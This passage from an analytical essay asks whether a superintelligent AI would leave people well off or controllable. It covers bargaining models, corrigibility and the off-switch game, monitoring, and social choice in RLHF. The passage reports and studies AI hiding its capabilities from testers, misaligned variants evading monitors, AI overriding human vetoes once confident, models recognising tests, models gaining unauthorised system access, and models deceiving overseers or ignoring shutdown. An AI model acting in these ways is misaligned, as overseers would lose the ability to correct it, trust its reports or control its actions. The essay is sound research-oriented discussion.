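The baseline differs from the disagreement point, which is what each side has if bargaining fails. Suppose a factory opens upstream from a village and, without an agreement, would take half the village's water. The villagers would accept a deal that left them 60% of their water, because it beats 50%, though they had 100% before the factory came. In the model, people's disagreement point is (1 − δ) × 0.63. The AI's is what it could get alone, minus γκ. The two sides agree on the share that maximises

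(people's gain over their disagreement point)^(1 − *p*) × (the AI's gain over its own)^*p*

This is a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, weighted by each side's bargaining power. Goldstein examined whether a deal would be better than war, while Mohseni asks whether it would leave people as well off as they were before AI, which is the no-loss standard of coexistence.

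### What exchange can protect

Take an AI that does not care about people at all (α = 0), and let people have no way to harm it (γ = 0). Working alone, it produces θκ. With people's help it produces κ(1 − *x*), so it will never give them more than 1 − θ of the resources. A deal can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ)

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, κ, because κ multiplies both sides of the AI's choice equally. An AI a thousand times more capable would make the same maximum offer if it depended on people just as much. If *s* = 10 and sustaining people's work takes no more than a tenth of the resources, exchange can protect people only while θ is below 0.9. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give people at most 0.05 of the resources, which gives them a payoff of at most about 0.39.

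The 0.9 threshold marks only where a good deal is possible, and the deal people actually get depends on bargaining power. If θ and δ are both 0.5 and x̄ is 0.05, people with equal bargaining power get a share of about 0.18, which is above the 0.1 they need. If the AI's bargaining power, *p*, rises to 0.9, their share falls to about 0.08. As *p* approaches 1, their payoff falls to their disagreement point or to *u*(x̄), whichever is higher. In this example that is 0.39, about 62% of what they had before AI. The AI then gives them just enough to keep them working, much as Thompson's autocrat does.

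Mohseni traces a path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. If people need a third of the resources (*s* = 3), a good deal remains possible until θ, the share of its productivity the AI would keep without people, reaches 0.67. But on his path people fall below their baseline when θ is about 0.34, at which point the AI would still lose roughly two-thirds of its productivity without them.

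Competition between AIs would help people. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, people's share can rise as high as 1 − θ, the full value of their help, but this is only 0.05 when θ = 0.95.

People have leverage over an AI if they can withhold something it needs or do it harm. When the AI needs nothing, they can only threaten harm, and at θ = 1 they can stay above their baseline only if γ exceeds xₕ. With *s* = 10, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Damage worth 5 units would be half the output of an AI of capability 10, well above that threshold, but only a twentieth of the output of an AI of capability 100, which is below it.

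Mohseni analyses law in the same way. Courts protect people by penalising theft, so they work while the penalty is large relative to what the AI can produce. A law that still held after people had lost all leverage would need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people's protection would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

At θ = 1, an AI gives people resources voluntarily only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share xₕ costs it κxₕ of goal output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. For this to be worthwhile, α must be at least

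κxₕ / (κxₕ + 0.63)

The bound depends only on the payoffs, not on how the two sides bargain. With *s* fixed at 10, it rises quickly towards 1. If AI raises human productivity as fast as its own capability grows, the bound does not rise, because the share that people need shrinks as fast as the AI's use for that share grows.

| AI capability (κ) | Lower bound on α if *s* stays at 10 | Lower bound on α if *s* = κ |
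|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Meeting the bound is necessary but may not be enough. If the AI had all the bargaining power, the required α at capability 100 would be 0.96 with *s* = 10 and 0.73 with *s* = 100. These numbers mean little on their own because α depends on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, but the choice of units does not affect whether the required α approaches 1.

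That result depends on the assumption that, as the AI's capability grows, another unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what the unit is worth to people. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. He tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters and found that 42% required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, while none required an α as high as 0.9 when it did not. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. An AI with a goal it could largely complete would be much safer than one that could always use more resources.

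The growth column is probably too hopeful over the long run, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If people could never manage on less than a thousandth of the resources, the bound would start rising again once capability passed 1,000, and would reach 0.99 at 100,000. But for an AI with a modest goal, or during a period of rapid shared growth, the column gives good reason to doubt that alignment must be perfect.

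Losing leverage does not by itself make people poorer, either. If the AI takes nothing that they use, δ is 0 and they keep what they had. Mohseni accepts this part of Barnett's objection, but adds that the AI could make δ positive without starting a war, by outbidding people for land and energy.

People may also value the power to correct the AI, as the control standard requires. Mohseni models this by giving control a weight in people's payoff, and finds that some alignment is then necessary even if the AI's goals are modest. More effective oversight requires more alignment, because an AI has more to lose by submitting to correction that works. An indifferent AI could keep people comfortable without giving up much, but it would have to give up more to let them overrule it.

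### Hidden capability and selection

People could try to stop AI development before they lose their leverage, since a stronger AI might not honour today's terms (Goldstein's commitment problem). In Mohseni's example, people dealing with an AI with no alignment halt development in 65% of the later situations he tests, even though both sides could have done better by continuing. At an alignment level (α) of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because a moderately aligned AI treats people generously at first and so gives them more to lose. These wasteful halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995. An enforceable promise would prevent them at any level of alignment, but people would have to obtain it while they could still stop development.

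They would also have to know when to stop. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing, η the chance that testers catch it hiding its ability, and ζ the cost of hiding. Every highly capable AI then hides if

ζ < (1 − η)*V*

With *V* = 10 and a 30% chance of detection, an AI can expect to gain 7 by hiding, well above the 2 it loses by doing so. The same is true of an aligned AI that values continuing, so in this model catching an AI hiding does not show that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. His conclusion assumes that an aligned AI would be willing to deceive its testers, but developers could try to train one that puts honesty ahead of its own continuation.

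Alignment also has to last. Developers copy, modify and retire AI models, and some variants will leave people less than others do. Suppose each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves people a share *a*, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch the misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. It spreads if

σ*q* < *a*

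If aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources to people, a misaligned variant dies out when it has a 30% chance of being caught and losing half its resources, because its expected loss (0.15) is more than the tenth that aligned variants give up. If the chance of being caught falls to 15%, the expected loss is only 0.075 and the misaligned variant spreads. When AIs do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common, which creates a tipping point. If the detection rate starts at 40% and the penalty stays the same, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more.

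One caring AI would not be enough either, because it would give resources away while less generous rivals kept theirs and grew. In Mohseni's model, a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources eventually reduces people's share to xₕ or below.

The assumption that greedier variants spread faster is questionable. Companies and customers currently decide which models survive, and they can choose models that behave well. Mohseni counts those choices as sanctions, so his result depends on how reliably people choose well-behaved models. An AI that could acquire its own computing power would escape much of that selection.

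### Who has the leverage?

So far we have assumed that each side bargains as one party, but people are divided into groups that can compete with each other. Suppose several identical groups can supply an input the AI needs. They will undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A group has leverage when it controls something scarce that the AI cannot get elsewhere.

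Mohseni works through a case in which 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, likely computer chips, with *s* = 10 and κ = 100. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment level (α) of 0.81 to do so when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni also assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. When he gives them the same values as the elite on both, they need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The example therefore shows a risk of concentrated control, not an inevitable result.

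The result also exposes a weakness in Thompson's idea of producing only for subsistence. Any group that stopped doing this could profit by selling to the AI, so people would need something like a worldwide union. If AI remained an obedient tool, people would be bargaining with those who controlled it, and α would measure how much the controllers cared about everyone else.

Treating the AIs as a single party may also be misleading. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. Each makes phantom bookings to secure seats for its users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Competition like this could leave people worse off even if each AI served its own user faithfully, and a model with one AI and one bargain cannot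 represent that harm.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that Nash's framework is too individualistic. They prefer tools such as Berge equilibria, in which each party's choices serve the other's interests. But an AI that acted for people's benefit would already have the concern for them that trade was supposed to replace.

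### Where the two models disagree

Thompson and Mohseni largely agree that an AI would leave people enough to stay productive for as long as it needed them. This would avert extinction, but might still leave people poorer than before. The two disagree about the assumption that people's continued work is worth more to the AI than the resources people use.

In Thompson's formula, the AI can gain from restraint only if *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that it gets more each period by taxing people than it would after ruining them. He defends this condition in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, since a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. But suppose its robots could run the seized mines and yield 7 per period, while taxing people yields 6. Taking everything would then bring in 10 now and 7 in every later period, which is more than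 6 throughout, so the AI would not hold back however patient it was. This is Smith's energy exception again, since Thompson's argument fails if the AI can build more of itself with few resources.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he expects would have little reason to steal. He suggests that people could pay it to stop harmful side effects such as pollution. But an AI that didn't need people's work could still want their land. An AI that wanted nothing people had would not take their property, but they would have nothing to offer it in return for stopping the harm.

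Biology offers some evidence that a partnership lasts only as long as the stronger partner needs the weaker one, and that the stronger partner controls it. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They have survived inside far larger hosts, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for. Nearly all other complex cells still have mitochondria because they have no substitute for them.

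Horses are a closer comparison. After tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, the United States lost most of its horses and mules, even though horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. City land and the human time needed to care for horses had become worth more in other uses. Smith points out that feed was not the main problem, since calories became cheaper.

Unlike those horses, people today own the data centres, run the power stations and can still pass laws about both. The horse comparison fits a future in which people have already lost that leverage. Mohseni assumes this will happen as AI learns to do all human work and robots take over the supply chain for computing. But he allows that new human tasks might keep appearing, in which case θ might never reach 1. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, because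 capability tests alone would not show that AI was ceasing to need them.

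## Could an AI be built that cares about people or lets them correct it?

Once an AI no longer needed people, trade would stop protecting them. Coexistence would then depend on the AI caring about people, or at least letting them correct it or switch it off. A caring AI could meet the survival and no-loss standards of coexistence even if people controlled nothing. An AI that accepted correction would come closer to meeting the control standard, and its developers could repair it if its goals turned out to be wrong.

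### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, proposed that developers give AI models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. He thinks attempts to keep machines permanently subservient will fail (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby can't outwit or overpower her, but she responds to its crying because she cares about it.

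A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself and delete its instinct to care for people. Hinton, quoted by SaskToday, answers that most caring AIs would not want to, because they would not want people to die. Here instrumental convergence would benefit people, because an AI that cares about them would have a reason to preserve that goal. Unfortunately, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care would have the same reason to keep that idea.

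Hinton's comparison doesn't show how to give an AI a maternal instinct. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, as animals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. Developers have to rely on training, which rewards what an AI does and may teach it to act caringly only when someone is rating it. A mother who would die for her own child may also do little for a stranger's, so an AI with a similar instinct might protect only its owner or the citizens of one country.

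Babies don't control very much, either. A baby can get its mother to bring milk, but she decides where they live and takes scissors away from it. Children eventually grow up and make these decisions themselves, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Hinton's proposal could therefore meet the survival standard, and probably the no-loss standard, but it would not leave people in control.

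Mossakowski and Grass make people the parents instead. They argue that permanent control over an AI with its own aims could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent, so developers should loosen control as the AI matures, until people negotiate with it as an independent party. But parents know roughly how children turn out because people have raised billions of them, and nobody has raised an AGI. An AGI that wanted its freedom would also have a reason to behave well until it was free.

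### Would slight kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, argued in online discussions in 2023 that an AI might spare humanity even if it were only slightly kind. Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If an AI gave one-millionth of its concern to people and the rest to a project that used energy, it would value leaving Earth that sunlight about 2,200 times as much as using it for the project. Developers also train AI on human writing, much of which expresses concern for weaker creatures, so some of that concern might survive in a superintelligence.

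Critics such as Nate Soares reply that an AI built to care about people might care about a distorted version of what they want. An AI that learned kindness from conversations that users rated for satisfaction might come to value satisfied users, and the easiest way to get them could be to alter people's brains or replace people with simpler beings that are always content. An AI that tried to respect people's preferences would face a similar difficulty, because it could go by what people say they want, what they would want if they knew more, or what they would want after a long talk with the AI. These differ little when an AI can only answer questions, but a superintelligence could take any of them to an extreme.

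Slight kindness could still help despite this objection, because even a distorted form of it might lead the AI to leave people alone, which would meet the survival standard. But sparing people could require the AI to give up more than sunlight. If free people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a rival that destroyed the AI, leaving them free would reduce what it could expect to achieve by a thousandth. That is a thousand times more than an AI that devoted one-millionth of its concern to people would be willing to give up. It could keep them alive and give up less by taking away their computers.

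Slight kindness is therefore most plausible as protection against extinction. In Mohseni's model, the AI must care much more about people, mainly because they need a far larger share of its resources.

### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied it formally in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility".

It is difficult to build an AI that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. If an AI expects 10 units of value from finishing its task and none from shutdown, it has a reason to disable the switch. If its developers then add a reward of 20 for shutdown, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten people into pressing it. The 2015 paper explores a correction that makes the two outcomes worth exactly the same to the AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says this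 can achieve indifference at best. An indifferent AI has no reason to disable or press the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one or build one into its successor.

### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, favours a different approach, called an assistance game. The AI's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, applies this to a single decision. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the AI off.

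Suppose an AI that runs a city's water supply is considering a new treatment process. It believes the change has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to residents and a 0.3 probability of being worth −15, perhaps because they would hate the taste. Shutdown is worth 0.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
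| Defers to a person who always judges rightly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Defers to a person who is wrong 40% of the time | 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 15 | 2.4 |

The AI gains 4.5 by deferring to the perfect judge, because she stops the change only if it would do harm. The AI learns about its own goal from her decision, so it needs no special reward for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an AI never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The AI would learn nothing about its goal from a power cut. A power cut that struck half the time would reduce the expected value of the change to 1.25, so the AI would have a reason to prevent the cut.

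If the person is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than acting at once, so the AI would bypass her. In this example, the AI does better by deferring only if her error rate is below about 39%. The kind of error also matters, because deferring would still be worth 4.2 if she blocked 40% of good changes but never allowed a bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

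Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. That is sensible for a car, but a superintelligence might judge all of humanity to be as unfit to use an off switch as the toddler.

### When the AI judges better than people

As an AI learns more about what people want, it usually becomes more certain about whether an action is good. In the table below, the payoffs stay at +10 and −15, and only the AI's confidence changes.

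| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

In this model, an AI that is 99% sure would ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1.5% of the time. A superintelligence that judged better than people would therefore stop deferring to them on most questions, even if it wanted only to help. Yudkowsky calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that has already learned all it can from people learns nothing new from their objections.

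When an AI bypasses human judgment, outcomes suffer little if its confidence is justified, but they can suffer much more if it is overconfident. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a change is good at 99% when the true chance is 70%, and the human judge is wrong 10% of the time. The AI bypasses her and gets an average payoff of 2.5, although deferring to her would have averaged 5.85. If developers give the AI mistaken starting beliefs, it may therefore refuse correction when it most needs it. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism of assistance games in 2018.

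Developers could make the AI less certain about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to reduce the uncertainty. Their model also covers only one decision and assumes that the AI can learn about the person's preferences only from her response. If it had another source, the AI might disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source and then decide for itself.

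An assistance game can also account for people's wish to make their own decisions. If the AI is 99% sure and the person is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 5.88 and acting at once is worth 9.75. The AI would still defer if people valued making the choice themselves at 3.87 or more. That would preserve their right to make mistakes, but the AI would have to learn how much they valued making the choice, and it could get that wrong as well.

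### What tests of present models show

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means an AI tries to do the task people set it. Value alignment means it acts on broad principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the two main ways of training for alignment. Developers can reward behaviour that follows a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge, or train on data that steers the model towards a well-behaved character. Pachocki says the first method can fail in situations that training didn't cover, and the second can wear off when later training rewards success at very hard tasks.

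The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how an AI's values can generalise only partly. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned.

Some recent results are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits people gave it. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its testing, which it acknowledges still has limits. These results suggest that developers can train models to show some of the restraint that corrigibility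 requires.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It also reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared when tested as an agent without the public product's safeguards. A model can therefore respect its user's limits and still help that user harm someone else.

Outside evidence on the model's alignment is more limited. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

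AI may also help with alignment research. In an August 2026 study, AI systems that carried out research themselves reduced ten alignment failures. This is promising, but finding a failure that nobody has noticed may be harder than reducing a known one.

Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Researchers have also found that some models deceive their overseers or ignore instructions to shut down.

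OpenAI also reports that its newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Its models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. OpenAI rewards the answer but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Another AI or a person can then look for signs of trouble. Pachocki says OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra models show that the company can rely on this method less and less. He gives three reasons:

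- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so its training may also affect the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

He also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims can be true, but if monitoring becomes less reliable, developers have less evidence that a better-behaved model is really better aligned. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that examine a model's internal activity. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

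### Would these results carry over to a superintelligence?

Bengio and colleagues describe a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour later. This can happen even if developers specify the right goal perfectly. For example, an AI rewarded for accurate reports might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to write whatever passes its developers' checks. The two goals produce the same reports as long as people can check everything, but different reports once the work is too difficult to check, as much of a superintelligence's work would be.

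A superintelligence would also have opportunities that tests can't reproduce. A developer can simulate a chance to seize power but can't safely offer a real one, and an AI might behave well in the simulation only because it recognised it as a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe hidden misalignment in all situations. But it warns that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

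The number of tests matters too. If a model passed 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that made ten million important decisions would fail about 10,000 times. This assumes the decisions resemble the tests.

Greater ability can also make each failure more harmful. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card. If harmful acts became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, expected harm would rise tenfold.

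The evidence on whether alignment improves with ability is mixed. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, which suggests that greater ability need not make alignment worse. But Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to misalignment and deception as developers trained them with more computing power. A good theory of how AI generalises could help settle the question. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, so they might have to rely on an AI's work to decide whether to trust that AI.

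### Can people control what they do not understand?

OpenAI claims that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. One argument for this is that nobody can control a system they don't understand. Pachocki says researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, but no description that people can fully understand captures its overall behaviour.

People can control something without understanding it. A patient who knows no medicine can refuse an operation, and a passenger who can't drive can tell a taxi driver to stop. If a superintelligence always stopped when people told it to, they would control it in this basic sense, even if they couldn't understand its reasoning.

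But the power to stop a system is worth little to people who can't tell when to use it. In the water example, a resident who decided by tossing a coin would cut the expected value of the change from 2.5 to 1.25. She would do better to approve every proposal, which would keep the value at 2.5, the same as with no switch. The AI would then make the decisions in practice, even though she still had a veto.

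*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the person and the AI have different information. Suppose the AI has evidence that the new treatment is certainly worth +10, but the resident can't see that evidence and thinks the treatment has a 40% chance of being good. To her, the change is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −5, so she reasonably refuses. An AI that cared only about the result would overrule her. It could explain its evidence instead, but she might need a lifetime to check it. Even an honest summary could decide the matter for her, because two accurate summaries of a million-page plan could leave out different things and lead to opposite decisions.

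Whether a perfectly aligned AI would overrule people depends on which of their goals it shares. If it shared only their wish for health and prosperity, it might refuse to hand back a power grid that it ran better than they could. If it also gave enough weight to their wish to govern themselves, it would hand the grid back. OpenAI is therefore right about the first kind of AI but wrong to suggest that the second would deliberately take control. People could still become so dependent on the second kind that switching it off would do them too much harm.

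People can sometimes check work that they don't understand, such as a very long proof in Lean. Bengio and colleagues propose a comparable check on actions, using a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit that people had set. They expect it to become more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution.

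Such a checker would let people limit an AI without understanding its reasoning, but they would have to trust the checker's predictions, which nobody can verify line by line like a proof. They would also have to define harm. If the definition covered only injury and death, the checker could approve a plan to abolish elections if it predicted neither.

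## Would its goals conflict with what democratic publics want?

The sceptic's first premise, that a superintelligence's goals could conflict with what democratic publics choose, covers three different conflicts:

- The AI's goals match nobody's. A system that a government trained to raise economic output covers the farmland with data centres, which no voter wanted.
- The AI's goals match some people's and clash with other people's. A system faithfully serves a mining company, and the villages downstream lose their clean water.
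- The AI's goals match the public's wishes, but the AI decides in the public's place. A system works out correctly that most voters want to close a coal plant, and closes it without asking them.

Most technical work on alignment aims to keep AI from having goals that nobody shares. It does less to help the villages, because the mining company's AI already obeys the company. At the extreme, a few people could use an obedient AI to seize power. Alignment work may not help at all with the coal plant, where the AI understood what people wanted and gave it to them.

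### Deciding in the public's place

Someone who values democracy as a procedure has a complaint about the coal plant, while someone who values it only for its results does not. On the procedural view, a decision binds people fairly because they had an equal say in it and can reverse it later. A man who fills in his sister's ballot exactly as she would have still deprives her of that say.

In practice, nobody could check whether the AI had predicted a vote correctly if the vote was never held. A system that was right 97% of the time would get three decisions in a hundred wrong, and people would not know which ones. Campaigns also change minds, so voters may want something different after six weeks of argument. Trivedi and colleagues add that arrangements for living together work only while people accept them, and that people resist or withdraw when others bypass them on important decisions.

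Present models are not good at this kind of prediction. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models that estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that a woman would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single set of values can faithfully summarise the models' answers. A superintelligence would probably predict better, but that would not answer the complaint about procedure.

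Democracies let unelected experts decide some things, such as interest rates and court cases, but legislatures set the terms and can change them. Delegating decisions to a superintelligence would meet the control standard of coexistence only if people could take those decisions back.

### Does the public want one thing?

An AI that tried to carry out the public's wishes would first have to find out what they were. Suppose a country can afford only one of three policies, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

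| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | Hospitals | Railways | Tax cuts |
| Commuters | Railways | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| Business owners | Tax cuts | Hospitals | Railways |

Two-thirds of voters prefer hospitals to railways, two-thirds prefer railways to tax cuts, and two-thirds prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI chose, two-thirds of voters would prefer something else. Voting on two options at a time would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between hospitals and railways, hospitals win and then lose to tax cuts, but if it is between railways and tax cuts, railways win and then lose to hospitals.

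In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always do all of the following:

- give a consistent ranking, with no cycles, whatever rankings people hold
- put one option above another if everybody does
- compare two options using only people's views about those two
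- avoid giving one person the final word on every comparison.

Arrow's theorem means that "do what the public wants" is an incomplete instruction. An AI that followed it would have to choose how to combine people's views, and when opinion was divided, that choice could decide the outcome. This strengthens the case for valuing procedure, since people who disagree about policy can still agree on how to settle the matter. The theorem doesn't make democracy impossible, however. Every voting system breaks one of the conditions in some cases, but cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a method that used reliable information about how strongly people felt could avoid its result.

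### What training does when people disagree

AI developers already use a method of combining views, though few describe it as a voting system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons, then train the AI to give answers that score highly. The scoring model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

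e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

where *u* is the score. Each answer gets one score, even if the raters disagree about it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied these scores when the training data does not record who made each comparison. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, the scores rank answers as a voting rule called the Borda count would. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer.

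Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

Training would favour B, although most raters prefer A. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won by 60% to 40%, even though C is nobody's favourite. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

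Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers come from richer families. These richer students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for each poorer student and −1 for each richer student, whose time it wastes. If a fifth of the students are poorer, including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of ratings go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't conclude that developers should simply follow the strongest feelings, which could give extremists control.

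They suggest giving each answer a range of scores, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tried this on ratings that mixed two aims, being helpful and avoiding harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard scoring model rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. This is a useful safeguard, but it is also a political choice, because it gives something close to a veto to whoever objects most.

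### Proposals for a divided public

Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that developers should make such choices openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views. Developers would have to justify whom they ask, what they ask and how they combine the replies. Later that year, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that, in a simplified setting, standard scoring methods for combining raters' preferences can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

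Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI should represent people's disagreements instead of averaging their views. They described three forms of this "pluralistic" alignment. If asked how the country in the voting example should spend its money, a model could set out the reasonable case for each policy, argue from whichever viewpoint the user chose, or recommend each policy as often as the population does, which here would be a third of the time.

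The form that lets users choose a viewpoint has done poorly in tests. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. Even when a program had optimised the prompts for the task, the models' answers differed from people's answers 1.94 times as much, on average, as answers from people in different countries differed from each other.

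Better models may fix that, but pluralism suits conversation more than action. A chatbot can give a million users different answers about the budget, but a superintelligence that ran the treasury would have to adopt a single budget, and so would again face the problem of combining people's views.

### What values do models express?

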